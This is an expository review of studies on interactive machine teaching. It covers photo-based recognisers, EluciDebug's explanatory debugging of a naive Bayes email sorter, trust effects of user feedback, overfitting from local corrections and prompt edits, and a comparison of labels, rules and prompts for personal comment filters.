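Unlike CueFlik's users, who chose from pictures that a search engine had found, people who take their own pictures have to supply the variety themselves. For *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020) recruited 100 people online to teach a recogniser to tell apart three similar objects from their homes, such as three spice jars. Participants took 30 photographs of each object with their phones, tested the recogniser on 15 more, then took a fresh set of 90 and tested again. The researchers asked for a recogniser that worked "anywhere, anytime, for anyone" and promised a bonus for passing a robustness test.

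Hong and colleagues then checked which conditions people had varied, in the first training set and in the test that followed.

| What participants varied | Training photos | Test photos |
|---|---|---|
| Distance (size in the frame) | 65 | 57 |
| Viewpoint | 63 | 49 |
| Background | 39 | 21 |
| Lighting | 19 | 6 |
| None of these | 23 | 30 |

These figures are based on a lenient criterion. A participant counted as varying the distance if only two photographs of one object differed enough in distance, even if the rest were alike. Even so, only 11 people varied all four conditions. People mostly made changes that only required moving the phone, and seldom carried the object to another room or switched on a lamp.

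Some people avoided variety on purpose. One described the aim as "Keeping the pictures the same". Others wrongly thought the recogniser would read the labels, though this is a fair expectation of current multimodal models. Four people also photographed the contents of the package, such as loose cinnamon.

Another 47 people varied a condition for one or two of their objects but not for all three. This can be worse than not varying it at all. If two jars always stand on the kitchen table and the third appears all over the house, the table becomes a clue to which jar is in the picture. One participant similarly suspected that a black stove behind the curry might have looked like the black cap on the cumin.

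Testing did little to expose these gaps, because people varied their test photographs even less than their teaching photographs. This is partly because 15 test photographs leave less room for variety than 90 teaching photographs. But 30 people varied nothing when testing, so they learned nothing about whether the recogniser was robust.

After the test, 22 people said they would change nothing. Their recognisers had averaged 0.98 out of 1 in their own tests, so they had little reason to change anything. Another 22 said they would add variety, and 13 of them introduced a new kind of variation in the second set. Across all participants, the average score rose from 0.746 to 0.749.

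The only significant change in the photographs was that fewer people varied the background the second time. Hong and colleagues suspect that people were making their training photographs more like their test photographs, which can raise the score but is a poor way to make a recogniser robust. However, the researchers compared around 25 features of the photographs, so about one result of that strength would be expected by chance alone.

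The scores can't show whether variety helped. Everyone had different objects and made their own test, so a high score may mean a good recogniser or an easy test. People also had to start again from nothing in the second round, so someone who had good photographs and lacked only a few backgrounds could not keep the first set and add to it, whereas a CueFlik user could.

### Pointing at what matters

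A recogniser can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. *Exploiting and Guiding User Interaction in Interactive Machine Teaching* (Zhou, 2022) shows two models that both identify a cup with about 70% confidence. A heat map of the image regions each model relied on highlights the cup for one model and the masked face of the person holding it for the other.

*Gesture-aware Interactive Machine Teaching with In-situ Object Annotations* (Zhou and Yatani, 2022) describes LookHere, a system that uses gestures people make anyway. The user holds up an object or points at it in front of a camera. One network finds the hands in the image, and a second uses the image and the hand outline to work out which object the user means. LookHere colours that object red on the screen. If the red patch is in the right place, the user clicks to save the picture, and LookHere stores the object's outline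 with it. The recogniser then trains to name the object and reproduce its outline, with equal weight on each task.

Zhou and Yatani encountered the variety problem themselves. They first trained the object-finding network on an existing collection of pictures showing 19 objects and two people's hands. It scored 0.895 on pictures from that collection, where 1 means the predicted and true outlines match exactly, but only 0.368 on pictures of many people with many objects. They collected 2,040 new pictures from 170 people, and training on most of these raised the score on the rest to 0.718.

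Twelve people with no background in machine learning then taught recognisers in four ways.

| Method | Time | Correct names | Outline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures only | 67 s | 85% | 0.14 |
| LookHere | 104 s | 82% | 0.61 |
| Pictures, then clicking on objects | 1,197 s | 88% | 0.72 |
| Pictures, then tracing objects | 1,483 s | 83% | 0.73 |

LookHere gave most of the benefit of hand-marked outlines in less than a tenth of the time. But neither kind of outline significantly improved how well the recognisers named objects. The test pictures came from the same person in the same session, so a recogniser that relied on the surroundings could still do well. Outlines ought to help more in a different room, but the study did not test this. The recognisers trained only on pictures scored lower on outlines partly because they had never been trained to produce them.

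LookHere's red patch let users review a picture before adding it as an example. Participants moved the object or changed their grip until the patch fitted, and one said this gave "a sense of control". If the patch would not fit, they could only skip the picture. In one failure, a woman pointed at an object on her head and LookHere marked the clock behind her instead. A participant asked for a way to click on the right object in such cases.

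LookHere does not encourage people to photograph the object in more places. Zhou proposed a separate display for that, which would show every saved picture as a rectangle coloured by class and the current camera view as a moving circle. Users would try to spread the rectangles of each class as widely as possible. A computer can measure how different two pictures are without training the recogniser first, so the guidance could appear while the user is still holding the object.

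This was a plan without results, and it could have the same problem as CueFlik's graph. Pictures can differ from one another without being useful. For example, a photograph of loose cinnamon would appear far from all the photographs of the jar, and the display would count that as an improvement.

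## Correcting the reasons behind an email sorter's decisions

Suppose Alice moves a message from Bob about hockey into her sports folder. The move shows her email sorter where that message belongs, but not whether she chose the folder because of Bob or because of hockey. If she can only label messages, she has to keep filing Bob's mail until the sorter learns the difference, and by then the hockey season may be over. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) use this example in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* to introduce EluciDebug, a sorter that lets the user correct the reason directly. EluciDebug shows which words led it to choose a folder, and the user can make a word more or less important, add words or remove them. The researchers call this explanatory debugging.

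### How the sorter weighs words

EluciDebug uses a naive Bayes classifier, a method that spam filters have long relied on. It treats each word in a message as a separate piece of evidence. For each folder it calculates

score = (folder's share of all filed messages) × P(word 1 | folder) × P(word 2 | folder) × …

and it picks the folder with the highest score. P(word | folder) is the estimated chance that a word taken at random from the folder's messages is that word:

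P(word | folder) = (p + F) / (the sum of p + F over all the words the sorter uses).

F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder. The term p, normally 1, keeps the whole score from becoming zero when a word has never appeared in the folder.

Suppose the sorter uses only three words, "ice", "run" and "season", and the Hockey and Baseball folders hold five messages each. The words have appeared 4, 0 and 1 times in Hockey, and 0, 2 and 3 times in Baseball. Adding 1 to each count gives a total of 8 for each folder.

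| Word | Baseball | Hockey | Hockey, after the user raises "season" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ice | 1/8 | 5/8 | 5/14 |
| run | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/14 |
| season | 4/8 | 2/8 | 8/14 |

A hockey message reads "The season opens on Friday". Only "season" counts, so the probability of Hockey is 2/8 divided by (2/8 + 4/8), or 33%, and the sorter picks Baseball. The user drags up the bar that shows how important "season" is to Hockey, and EluciDebug turns the bar's new height into a larger p. If p rises from 1 to 7, the probability of "season" in Hockey becomes 8/14. The message is now 53% likely to be about hockey, so the sorter moves it to the Hockey folder.

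The change also affects other messages. An advertisement for season tickets at the ballpark will also go to Hockey if "season" is the only word in it that the sorter uses. Even messages without "season" are affected, because the word probabilities in a folder must add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. For example, the probability that a message saying "a run of six wins, and back on the ice tonight" is about hockey drops from 63% to 35%, and this hockey message moves to Baseball. Such side effects are usually smaller when the sorter uses more words and the user drags the bar a shorter distance, but they are hard to foresee from the message on the screen.

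Folder sizes also affect the prediction. If Hockey held fifteen messages and Baseball five, and the word probabilities kept their original values, the sorter would give the message about Friday a 60% probability of belonging in Hockey without any correction.

As the user files more messages, F grows, and a fixed p would have less and less effect. To preserve the effect of the user's adjustment, EluciDebug raises p in proportion to F. If the count of "season" in Hockey doubles from 1 to 2, p doubles from 7 to 14.

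### Where users of the earlier versions got stuck

The group had already watched people struggle with this kind of correction. In *Fixing the Program My Computer Learned*, Kulesza, Wong and colleagues (2009) gave 11 pairs of students with no background in computer science an email sorter with five folders and 50 messages to file. The students could ask the sorter questions such as why a message would not go to the Bankruptcy folder. Part of the answer was a chart with a bar for each of the thousands of words in the mail, and the students could drag these bars towards "Required" or "Forbidden". They worked in pairs so that they would talk through their reasoning, and the researchers counted the points where students got stuck, called "barriers".

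The pairs hit an average of 29 barriers in 40 minutes, as often at the end as at the beginning. In 41% of cases they didn't know which word or message to change. One pair considered "working", "scheduling" and "scientist" in turn, and objected each time that the word could just as well indicate something else. In another 29% they couldn't tell how their changes affected the sorter's predictions. One student made "resume" a required word and then asked, "Why didn't it change it?"

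In *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification*, a longer report on the same study, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011) say that large folders caused much of the trouble students had predicting the effects of their changes. Some students concentrated on one folder at a time, and that folder came to dominate the sorter's predictions. A few more changes could then wrongly send dozens of other messages there. The students most often wanted specific advice about which word to change, by how much, and what would happen if they did, which accounted for 42% of their requests for information.

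*Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) later tested which information helps people correct a program that sorts passages of interview-like transcripts into categories. Each of 74 people tried two of four versions, all of which gave reasons for their predictions and let people supply their own. These corrections made the program significantly more accurate than people's category labels alone would have in only one version, where the average gain was 18%. That version added a pie chart of the program's confidence in each prediction and a bar showing how often it was choosing each category. Another version instead gave more detail about the program's reasoning, such as which missing words had affected a prediction. Neither that version nor one with both kinds of addition brought a significant improvement. Information about the program's output therefore seems to have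 been more useful than a fuller account of its logic, though results with the best version ranged from 33% worse to 204% better.

### Principles for explanations and corrections

The 2015 design rests on seven principles. The first three in the table concern explanations and the other four concern corrections.

| Principle | How EluciDebug applies it |
|---|---|
| Be sound: do not present the model as simpler than it is | It shows every word that counted towards a prediction, sized by its influence, along with the sizes of the folders |
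| Be complete: leave out nothing the model uses | It lists all the words the sorter can use and gives its confidence in each prediction |
| Don't overwhelm | It starts with only ten words |
| Be actionable: let the user correct the explanation itself | The bars that show a word's importance are also the controls for changing it |
| Be reversible | Users can undo any number of changes to the words |
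| Always honour the user's feedback | An adjusted word keeps its influence as the folders grow |
| Show small changes | Arrows mark each rise or fall in confidence, and a grey background marks messages that have just changed folder |

A complete explanation is hard to keep simple. The 2009 sorter displayed everything, and its users got lost among the words. For EluciDebug, Kulesza and colleagues shrank the model instead of hiding part of it. The sorter picks the ten words that best separate the two folders and ignores the rest until the user adds some. In preliminary tests, 50 words had given no better accuracy than ten.

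Reversibility is useful because users' corrections can make predictions worse, and because people experiment more freely when they can go back. In the 2009 sorter, users could reset a word with one click but could not take back a message once they had filed it, so the researchers suggested adding an "Unlearn" function. Undo works well with naive Bayes because the predictions depend only on the counts and the values of p. If a user undoes a change to a word and has filed nothing in the meantime, every message returns to its earlier prediction. By contrast, users can read InterPReT's strategy summaries but cannot edit them.

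### The EluciDebug experiment

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience and gave them 30 minutes to make the sorter as accurate as they could. The messages came from two online discussion groups, one about hockey and one about baseball. The sorter started with five labelled messages on each topic, and another 1,185 messages were unlabelled. Forty people used EluciDebug. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word controls, so they could only label messages.

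The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of the sorter's choices that were right with the share of relevant messages it found. A perfect score is 1. An action is labelling one message or adding, removing or adjusting one word.

| Average per person | EluciDebug | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Changes to words | 61 | none |
| Final F1 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
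| Improvement in F1 per action | 0.34% | 0.16% |
| Final F1, recalculated with all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Improvement per action, with all words | 0.97% | 0.65% |
| Score on the test of understanding (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

The claim that corrections were "up to twice as efficient" rests on comparing 0.34% with 0.16%. These figures measure efficiency per action, not per minute. The label-only sorter was also at a disadvantage because it always used exactly ten words, while people using EluciDebug added enough to finish with about 36 on average.

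The researchers recalculated the results using every word in the messages people had labelled, to test the effect of a larger vocabulary. The label-only group's score rose from 0.77 to 0.94, overtaking the EluciDebug group's. EluciDebug's advantage per action fell from about 2 times to about 1.5 times.

The recalculation used only the labels, not the changes to words. EluciDebug users, who gave 47 labels on average, scored 0.87 this way, slightly above the 0.85 they reached with their word changes included. Some of EluciDebug's benefit may have come from helping people choose which messages to label. When the researchers compared the groups after equal numbers of actions, the label-only group was never ahead with either vocabulary.

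Correcting words therefore makes most sense when labelled messages are scarce, such as when someone has just created a folder. Someone with a full inbox could do better by labelling a few messages a minute for half an hour, provided the sorter uses all the words. The word controls may have distracted people from labelling, since three EluciDebug users labelled nothing. However, the two groups reported similar workloads, and one person in the label-only group said the 30 minutes felt long.

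### What the 52% measures

The test of understanding was meant to assess participants' mental models, the internal pictures of how a system works that people use to predict what it will do. After the sorting task, participants read three short messages about swimming and tennis and learned that the sorter had been trained only on these. They then predicted how it would classify 12 new messages and explained why. The researchers graded only the explanations. The EluciDebug group averaged 15.8 points, 52% more than the label-only group's 10.4.

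Both groups did well on obvious words, such as the name of a sport. Most of the gap, 4.0 of the 5.4 points, came from words with no natural link to either topic, which counted only because they happened to appear in the training messages. But only the EluciDebug group had a chart of the important words in front of them during the test. The 52% therefore shows that people could read the explanation and apply it to new messages, but not how much they would have understood without it.

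Hardly anyone understood the role of folder size. The EluciDebug group averaged 1.8 out of 8 on those questions and the label-only group 0.6, a difference that could be due to chance. EluciDebug shows the folder sizes in every explanation, so people either overlooked them or didn't understand them. This gap is serious because large folders had caused so much trouble in the earlier study.

Across both groups, people who scored higher on the test tended to have more accurate sorters, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The experiment did not count barriers, so it does not show whether the shorter word list made it easier to decide what to change.

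### Whether giving feedback lowers trust

A user who understands a sorter better may still trust it less. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, asked 153 people to review 90 pictures in which a program had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. One group only marked each picture as right or wrong. The other group also fixed the mistakes by deleting or drawing boxes, and the researchers told them the program would learn from this. There was no program; the researchers had drawn the boxes by hand, and everyone saw 18 faulty pictures.

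The people who fixed the boxes gave lower estimates of the program's accuracy and said they trusted it less. This held whether errors became rarer, more common or stayed level over the three rounds. The effect was small; the type of feedback accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that fixing a mistake makes it more memorable because it takes more time and effort than approving a correct picture.

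This does not contradict the EluciDebug results. Kulesza and colleagues measured how accurate the sorter became and how well people could explain its decisions, while Honeycutt and colleagues measured people's opinion of a program that gave no reasons and never learned. The Honeycutt result still matters for systems that do learn, since people who underrate a system may stop using it when it would help them.

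The same researchers have since tested something closer to EluciDebug. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) describes a naive Bayes classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that counted most. Some participants could change the list of words, others could only correct the topic and rate the words, and a third group believed they were just checking quality. In one experiment with 144 online workers and another with 94 students, neither trust nor estimated accuracy differed significantly among the three groups.

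A new version of the face experiment, which reused some of the 2020 data, also found no significant difference in trust, and the difference in estimated accuracy narrowly missed significance. But the people who fixed boxes had a more negative view of how the program had changed over time. The evidence that giving feedback lowers trust is therefore weaker than the 2020 study suggested, though experiments of this size could miss a small effect.

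Honeycutt and colleagues think the text experiments turned out differently because choosing the five most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, whereas a face is either in the box or not. People giving their opinion may feel that they are shaping the system rather than fixing its mistakes. But the text classifier gave reasons for its decisions and the face detector didn't, which the researchers acknowledge could also explain the difference.

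In the text experiments, the classifier did not use any of the feedback, and its accuracy stayed at 80% throughout. Participants still thought it was getting better, even those who had no reason to expect any change. A user could easily conclude that a correction had worked when it had done nothing.

People's sense of their own understanding calls for the same caution. *Editable XAI* (2026) reports that people who could edit a model's rules felt they understood the model better than people who could only read the rules, but this result comes from their own ratings rather than a test.

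None of these experiments measured trust in a sorter that actually learned from corrections to its words. EluciDebug did learn from them, but Kulesza and colleagues asked only how helpful people found it. Its average rating was 4.8 out of 6, compared with 4.3 for the version that accepted only labels.

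## Corrections that fix one error and harm the rest

Raising the importance of "season" in an email sorter such as EluciDebug can put one hockey message in the right folder and push others into the wrong one. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) suspected that fixing errors as users notice them often makes a classifier worse, because people decide from the case in front of them without seeing the others. Users can safely work this way if side effects on other messages are rare, or if the good ones balance the bad.

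### How removing one word can backfire

Suppose a classifier scores the words in a film review and labels the review positive if the total is above zero. "Bad" counts −2 and "again" counts +1. A user notices that the classifier has labeled "Not bad, and I'd watch it again" negative, because its total is −1. The user removes "bad" from the classifier's vocabulary, which raises the total to +1, and the classifier now labels the review positive.

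Suppose that 100 of 1,000 reviews the user hasn't seen contain "bad". In 60 of these, the other words determine the classification, so removing "bad" changes nothing. In the other 40, the removal changes the result. Ten are praise, like the review on the screen, and are now classified correctly. Thirty are complaints, such as "So bad I'd never watch it again", and are now wrongly marked as positive. The user sees only the correction on the screen, but accuracy on the unseen reviews falls by two percentage points.

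A quick check might not reveal the damage. In a sample of 100 reviews, only about four would depend on "bad", and there is roughly a one-in-four chance that removing it would fix at least as many of them as it broke. The damage would usually be smaller in a real classifier, which retrains after each change and can give more weight to related words such as "awful".

### Fifty-six words, one at a time

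Wu and colleagues recruited 25 researchers and students who had taken a machine-learning course or built models. Each worked on a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, trained on 400 film reviews and using about 6,460 words and short phrases. The program showed 56 of the most informative words one at a time, each with ten review snippets that contained it and two F1 scores, one for the classifier with the word and one without. The scores came from 100 other reviews, the development set.

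Participants marked each word "relevant" or "not relevant". Marking a word "not relevant" deleted it and retrained the classifier, while marking it "relevant" changed nothing. Participants did not see which reviews the classifier had misread.

Users deleted 28 words on average. F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the development set but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on 2,500 reviews not used in the editing. The edits had fitted the classifier to the 100 reviews used to calculate the scores.

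Wu and colleagues report that the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.23) and conclude that editing brought no benefit on average. Their figures leave some doubt about whether it did harm. An average change of −0.011 with a standard deviation of 0.019 across 25 people would normally give a 95% interval of −0.019 to −0.003, which excludes zero, but they report an interval that includes zero. Some people did improve their classifiers, but the researchers could not find what set them apart.

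The scores were a poor guide. The two scores for a word typically differed by 0.04 to 0.05, which is a lot for one feature among thousands. Much of that difference was probably noise from the small development set and the randomness in growing a new forest. Participants also gave the scores little weight, rating their importance at 2.0 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for their own sense of whether a word was positive or negative. Their deletions agreed with the scores on about 14 words, and deleting the same number at random would have agreed on about 13.

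A separate experiment with 100 online workers used invented scores, including absurd ones such as a score indicating that "amazing" made predictions much worse. Here too, a word's emotional strength influenced people's choices about three times as much as its score did.

### Simulated users who never tire

Wu and colleagues ran 97,200 simulations to test whether people might do better with more time or a different kind of edit. The simulated users accepted or rejected each change according to the strength of the word's sentiment, the development score, or a mixture based on the practitioners' choices. They stopped only after 1,000 rejections in a row.

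Some deleted words, and others replaced a word with longer phrases, such as "destroy" with "destroy the movie". A third group took the most badly misclassified document and edited its words until the classifier classified it correctly, which most closely resembles a user fixing visible errors. The researchers expected this strategy to be the worst, but none of the three had a significant effect on average performance, though other conditions did.

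| Condition | Average effect of edits on unseen cases |
|---|---|
| 500 labelled items | Gain |
| 1,000 labelled items | No clear effect |
| 5,000 labelled items | Loss |
| Film reviews | Small gain |
| Tweets, or spam in email | Loss |
| Logistic regression (adds up weighted words) | Loss |
| Random forest or support vector machine | No clear effect |
| Strictest limit on how closely the model fits its data | Gain, but the classifier was still poor |

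Each item count includes the development set, which made up a fifth of it. As with EluciDebug, working on words helped most when there were few labelled items. With 5,000 items, the data are usually a better guide to a word's meaning than a person's general impression of it.

These averages are precise because there were many runs, but the simulated users took each word's sentiment from a dictionary that ignores context. It rates "Oscar" as neutral, for example, although the word is high praise in a film review. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about what a real expert could add.

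### Counting the same evidence twice

Users can also cause overfitting by agreeing with the system, as Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) describe in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*. The system shows the user a pattern it found in its training data, and the user then reports a belief that partly repeats that pattern. If the system treats the report as independent knowledge, it counts the same evidence twice and gives too much weight to a pattern that may have appeared in the training data only by chance.

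Daee and colleagues tested this with Amazon reviews of kitchen products. A model predicted each review's star rating from 824 words and two-word phrases, with only 500 reviews to learn from. Participants saw 70 of these terms and moved a slider to show how likely each was to be relevant to the rating. The sliders started at zero for one group and at the model's estimates for the other.

The model estimated the relevance of "best" at 89%, and people who saw that figure answered 90% on average, so they added almost no information. But a system that treats their 90% as new evidence multiplies the two odds, 0.89/0.11 and 0.90/0.10, and gets 73 to 1, or 98.6%.

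The correction assumes that people combine the displayed estimate with their own knowledge according to Bayes' rule. Under that rule, the odds a person reports are the displayed odds multiplied by the strength of the person's own evidence. Dividing recovers that strength:

user's own evidence = [q / (1 − q)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)],

where p is the probability on display and q is the user's answer. For "best" the result is 9 ÷ 8.1, or about 1.1. A value of 1 would mean no new information, so the model barely moves and ends at 90%.

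The correction also helps when the user disagrees. The model gave "recommend" only 16%, and people who saw this answered 74%. Without the correction, the model would count its own doubts twice and end at 35%. With it, the user's evidence comes to about 15, and the model ends at 74%. (These sums treat each word separately, whereas the real model updates all of them together.)

Forty-eight people took part, and the analysis covers 45 of them. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted ratings on 4,649 new reviews, where lower is better.

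| Feedback | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.835 |
| Sliders started at zero | 1.749 |
| Sliders started at the model's estimates | 1.744 |
| The same answers, corrected | 1.705 |

The correction reduced the error for all 22 people who had seen the estimates. Their feedback helped even without the correction, so double counting had made it less useful but not harmful.

People are not ideal reasoners, and ten of the 22 said they had not paid much attention to the estimates. If someone ignores the 89% and arrives at 90% independently, the correction discards real knowledge. It still reduced the error for those ten, though by less on average. It also requires knowing exactly what the user saw and getting a probability back, so it can't be applied to most corrections that users give in ordinary language.

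### When pointing out words does help

The best evidence for letting users label words comes from *End-User Feature Labeling* (Das, Moore and colleagues, 2013), a study at Oregon State University. Forty-three people with no background in machine learning saw 24 messages from online groups about computers, things for sale, medicine and outer space. In twelve minutes, they each highlighted about 32 words or phrases they thought typical of a topic. All three learning methods tested classified new messages significantly better with these highlights added than with the 24 labelled messages alone.

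About 40% of the highlighted features, such as the phrase "space shuttle" or the combination of "cold" and "flu", were new to the system. When the researchers left out the new features, only two of the three methods still improved significantly.

Participants were less effective than an oracle, a program that picked the most predictive words using every label in the collection. The gap reached about ten percentage points of F1 for some methods. But the oracle's top word for medicine was "writes", which no participant chose. That word is useful only because of some quirk of this collection, while the participants' words had more to do with the topics. Raghavan, Madani and Jones, in *InterActive Feature Selection*, also found large potential gains from feedback on words, but they assumed an oracle.

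The results depended heavily on the learning method. Das and colleagues also tried methods that learn from unlabelled messages. One of these improved with the oracle's words, but with the participants' words it did worse than a plain classifier that didn't use those words.

| | Wu and colleagues | Daee and colleagues | Das and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled items for training | 400 | 500 | 24 |
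| Edit | Keep or delete a word | Rate a word's relevance | Link a word or phrase to a topic |
| What people saw of the model | Two scores per word | Its estimates, or nothing | Nothing |
| Result on new cases | No gain | Gain | Gain |

The amount of starting data explains part of the difference. With six messages per topic, the training data may not include the word "shuttle", so a user who links it to outer space adds new information. But participants in Daee and colleagues' study still helped, even though it started with slightly more data than Wu and colleagues' study.

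The type of edit probably matters more. In the study by Wu and colleagues, participants could affect the model only by removing information. Someone who knew that "awful" was important could mark it "relevant", but this did nothing. Participants in the Oregon State study could add information, and the two methods that coped best with their choices treated them as evidence to weigh against the labelled messages. Those participants also saw no scores or predictions, so they had no feedback from the model to overfit to or repeat. No study has varied these factors one at a time, and the tasks also differed, so it is uncertain how much each factor matters.

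### The same problem in prompts

Most people who adjust a text classifier now do it by editing a prompt, the instructions and examples given to a language model. They still judge each change from the few outputs they look at. In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) asked 20 people, nearly all graduate students, to get a language model to rate the sentiment of tweets about COVID as they would themselves. Participants wrote rules and examples, reviewed the model's ratings and revised the prompt at least four times. They then rated 50 other tweets by hand, and the researchers compared these ratings with the model's ratings under every version of the prompt.

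After four revisions, average accuracy had risen from 0.542 to 0.553. Nine people's prompts had improved, ten had become worse and one was unchanged. Each tweet in the test changed a prompt's accuracy by two percentage points, so many of the individual changes could be due to chance, but there was little sign of overall progress.

Six of the ten people who received 50 tweets per round improved, compared with three of the ten who received 10. The group that received 10 started with better prompts, so the difference may partly reflect how much room each group had to improve rather than a benefit of reviewing more cases. That group was still ahead after four revisions (0.570 against 0.536).

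Only two of the eight people who read the model's explanations improved, compared with seven of the twelve who did not read them. Those who read the explanations also had a head start. But their ratings agreed more closely with one another, and He and colleagues suggest that the explanations had drawn them towards the model's view. If so, their feedback partly repeated what the model had already told them, which resembles double counting.

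Programs that edit prompts automatically can make the same mistake as people. In a case reported in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), a program proposed 20 changes to a question-answering prompt and accepted the one that raised F1 by 0.8 points on the questions used for selection. The change told the model to include qualifiers in its answers. On 500 test questions, it made the answers longer and lowered F1 by 6.2 points.

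### Checking cases the user isn't looking at

That program had checked its change on separate questions, but the harmful change still passed. The more edits a person or program tries against the same cases, the more likely one is to pass by luck. Daee and colleagues point out that a validation set becomes another training set once users act on its results. A fair test therefore needs a further set that nobody consults while editing. *From Tool to Teammate* (2026) recommends choosing the best version of a prompt on held-out data instead of assuming that the latest is best. The drawback for end users is that labelling fifty cases takes some effort and still gives only a rough estimate.

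A preview shows what a change would do before the user commits to it. The paired scores in the study by Wu and colleagues were a preview, and they didn't help. A list of the cases that would change gives the user more to judge. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2025) describes a tool for writing content-moderation prompts that includes such a list. When the user marks a decision as wrong and explains why, the tool generates similar comments for the user to label and keeps them as permanent tests. It then suggests a new prompt and shows the old and new decisions side by side.

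Sixteen students with some knowledge of AI used this tool and a simpler one for up to ten minutes each, then labelled 20 real comments. Prompts from the full tool matched their labels better, with an F1 of 0.69 against 0.56 (p = 0.024). The simpler tool lacked generated comments and suggested wording, so the study does not show how much the side-by-side view contributed. About half of the test comments in the full tool had exposed a mistake at some point, so they are useful for catching old errors that return but would underestimate overall accuracy.

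Aggregate views show how a correction affects all cases at once. In *Orbit*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that shows how a change to a product search's ranking formula affects the search being corrected, other searches and the overall measures. They gave 12 professionals complaints about single searches, such as one for "30 quart coolers" that returned other sizes. With the tool, people made an average of 12.4 checks beyond the original complaint and the overall measures, compared with 0.6 in their usual programming notebooks. They also tried nearly three times as many alternatives. Yang and colleagues did not measure whether the final rankings were better, because there is no single right balance between goals such as relevance and popularity.

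A simpler remedy is to show some successes next to each failure. In *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization*, a 2026 paper on automatic prompt repair, a language model given only wrong answers raised accuracy on new questions by 3.2 percentage points with one edit to the prompt. Adding right answers to similar questions increased the gain to 9.0 points, and even randomly chosen successes and failures raised accuracy by 7.6. No one has run the same comparison with people, but it would be easy to try. The user about to delete "bad" would see the misread review next to a few complaints that the classifier gets right only because of that word.

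## Building a personal comment filter with examples, rules or prompts

The studies of word edits and prompts used different tasks and people, so they cannot show which kind of teaching works best. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared labelling examples, writing rules and writing prompts for a language model by having the same 37 people build a comment filter with each method.

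The participants, mostly undergraduates with no programming experience, imagined that they ran a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had gone viral. Each participant first marked 100 comments "Keep" or "Remove", and these labels became the standard for testing that participant's filters. The comments came from three real videos by The Young Turks, a left-leaning news show. On average, participants wanted to remove 35 of the 100. They often disagreed, and for half of the comments, at most 75% of them chose the same label.

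Participants then used the systems in random order for 15 minutes each, not counting time waiting for the computer. The researchers saved a copy of each filter every 30 seconds and scored each copy against the participant's own standard.

### How each system reached a decision

The label system showed comments in batches for the user to mark. A pretrained network turned each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a naive Bayes classifier learned from these numbers which comments to remove. The system used active learning to choose each new batch, picking the comments whose estimated chance of removal was closest to 50%. Users could review the comments they had marked "Remove", but not the current filter's predictions for other comments, because seeing these had confused people in the pilot tests.

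In the rule system, each rule had one or two lists of phrases and an optional list of exceptions. One participant's rule removed any comment that contained both a political term such as "GOP" or "conservative" and one of the words "kill", "dead" or "violence". A language model suggested similar phrases, and the system could catch altered spellings such as "coooool". Users saw which example comments their rules removed and which phrase triggered each removal.

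In the prompt system, each prompt described one kind of unwanted comment, and users could add examples of what to catch and what to leave. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 checked the comments against each prompt separately, ten comments at a time. The researchers had first tried sending all of a user's prompts in one request, but the model sometimes skipped comments or ignored a prompt. Users saw which prompt had removed a comment but not why, because earlier studies had found that a model's explanations of its decisions could be inaccurate.

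The rule and prompt systems removed a comment if any one rule or prompt matched it. Adding a rule or prompt could therefore only remove more comments, and deleting one restored the comments that no other rule or prompt matched. In the label system, a new label retrained the classifier and could change any decision. Users also could not trace a mistake to the labels that caused it.

### Precision, recall and F1

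Precision is the share of removed comments that the user wanted to remove. Recall is the share of unwanted comments that the filter caught. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a user wants to remove 35 of 100 comments. A cautious filter removes 30 comments, of which 18 are unwanted. A broad filter removes 46, of which 26 are unwanted.

| | Cautious filter | Broad filter |
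|---|---|---|
| Precision | 18/30 = 0.60 | 26/46 = 0.57 |
| Recall | 18/35 = 0.51 | 26/35 = 0.74 |
| F1 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy (share of all decisions that are right) | 71% | 71% |

The broad filter catches eight more unwanted comments but also removes eight more that the user wanted to keep, so its accuracy is the same. Its F1 score is higher because F1 does not count the harmless comments that a filter leaves alone.

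### Prompts caught more, at a price

The table shows the differences between the average scores after 15 minutes. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| | Prompts minus labels | Prompts minus rules | Rules minus labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.074 | −0.023 | 0.097* |
| Recall | 0.205* | 0.232* | −0.027 |
| F1 | 0.141* | 0.105* | 0.036 |
| Accuracy | −0.003 | 0.001 | −0.004 |

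Prompts clearly had the highest recall and F1. Rules were more precise than labels, and their precision was nearly the same as that of prompts. Prompts were also more precise than labels, but that difference narrowly missed significance.

With 35 unwanted comments, a gain of 0.232 in recall means that prompts caught about eight more of them than rules did. Since accuracy was equal, prompts must also have removed about eight more comments that people wanted to keep. The real filters therefore differed in much the same way as the cautious and broad filters above. On average, prompts were no better than rules for someone who minds losing a wanted comment as much as seeing an unwanted one.

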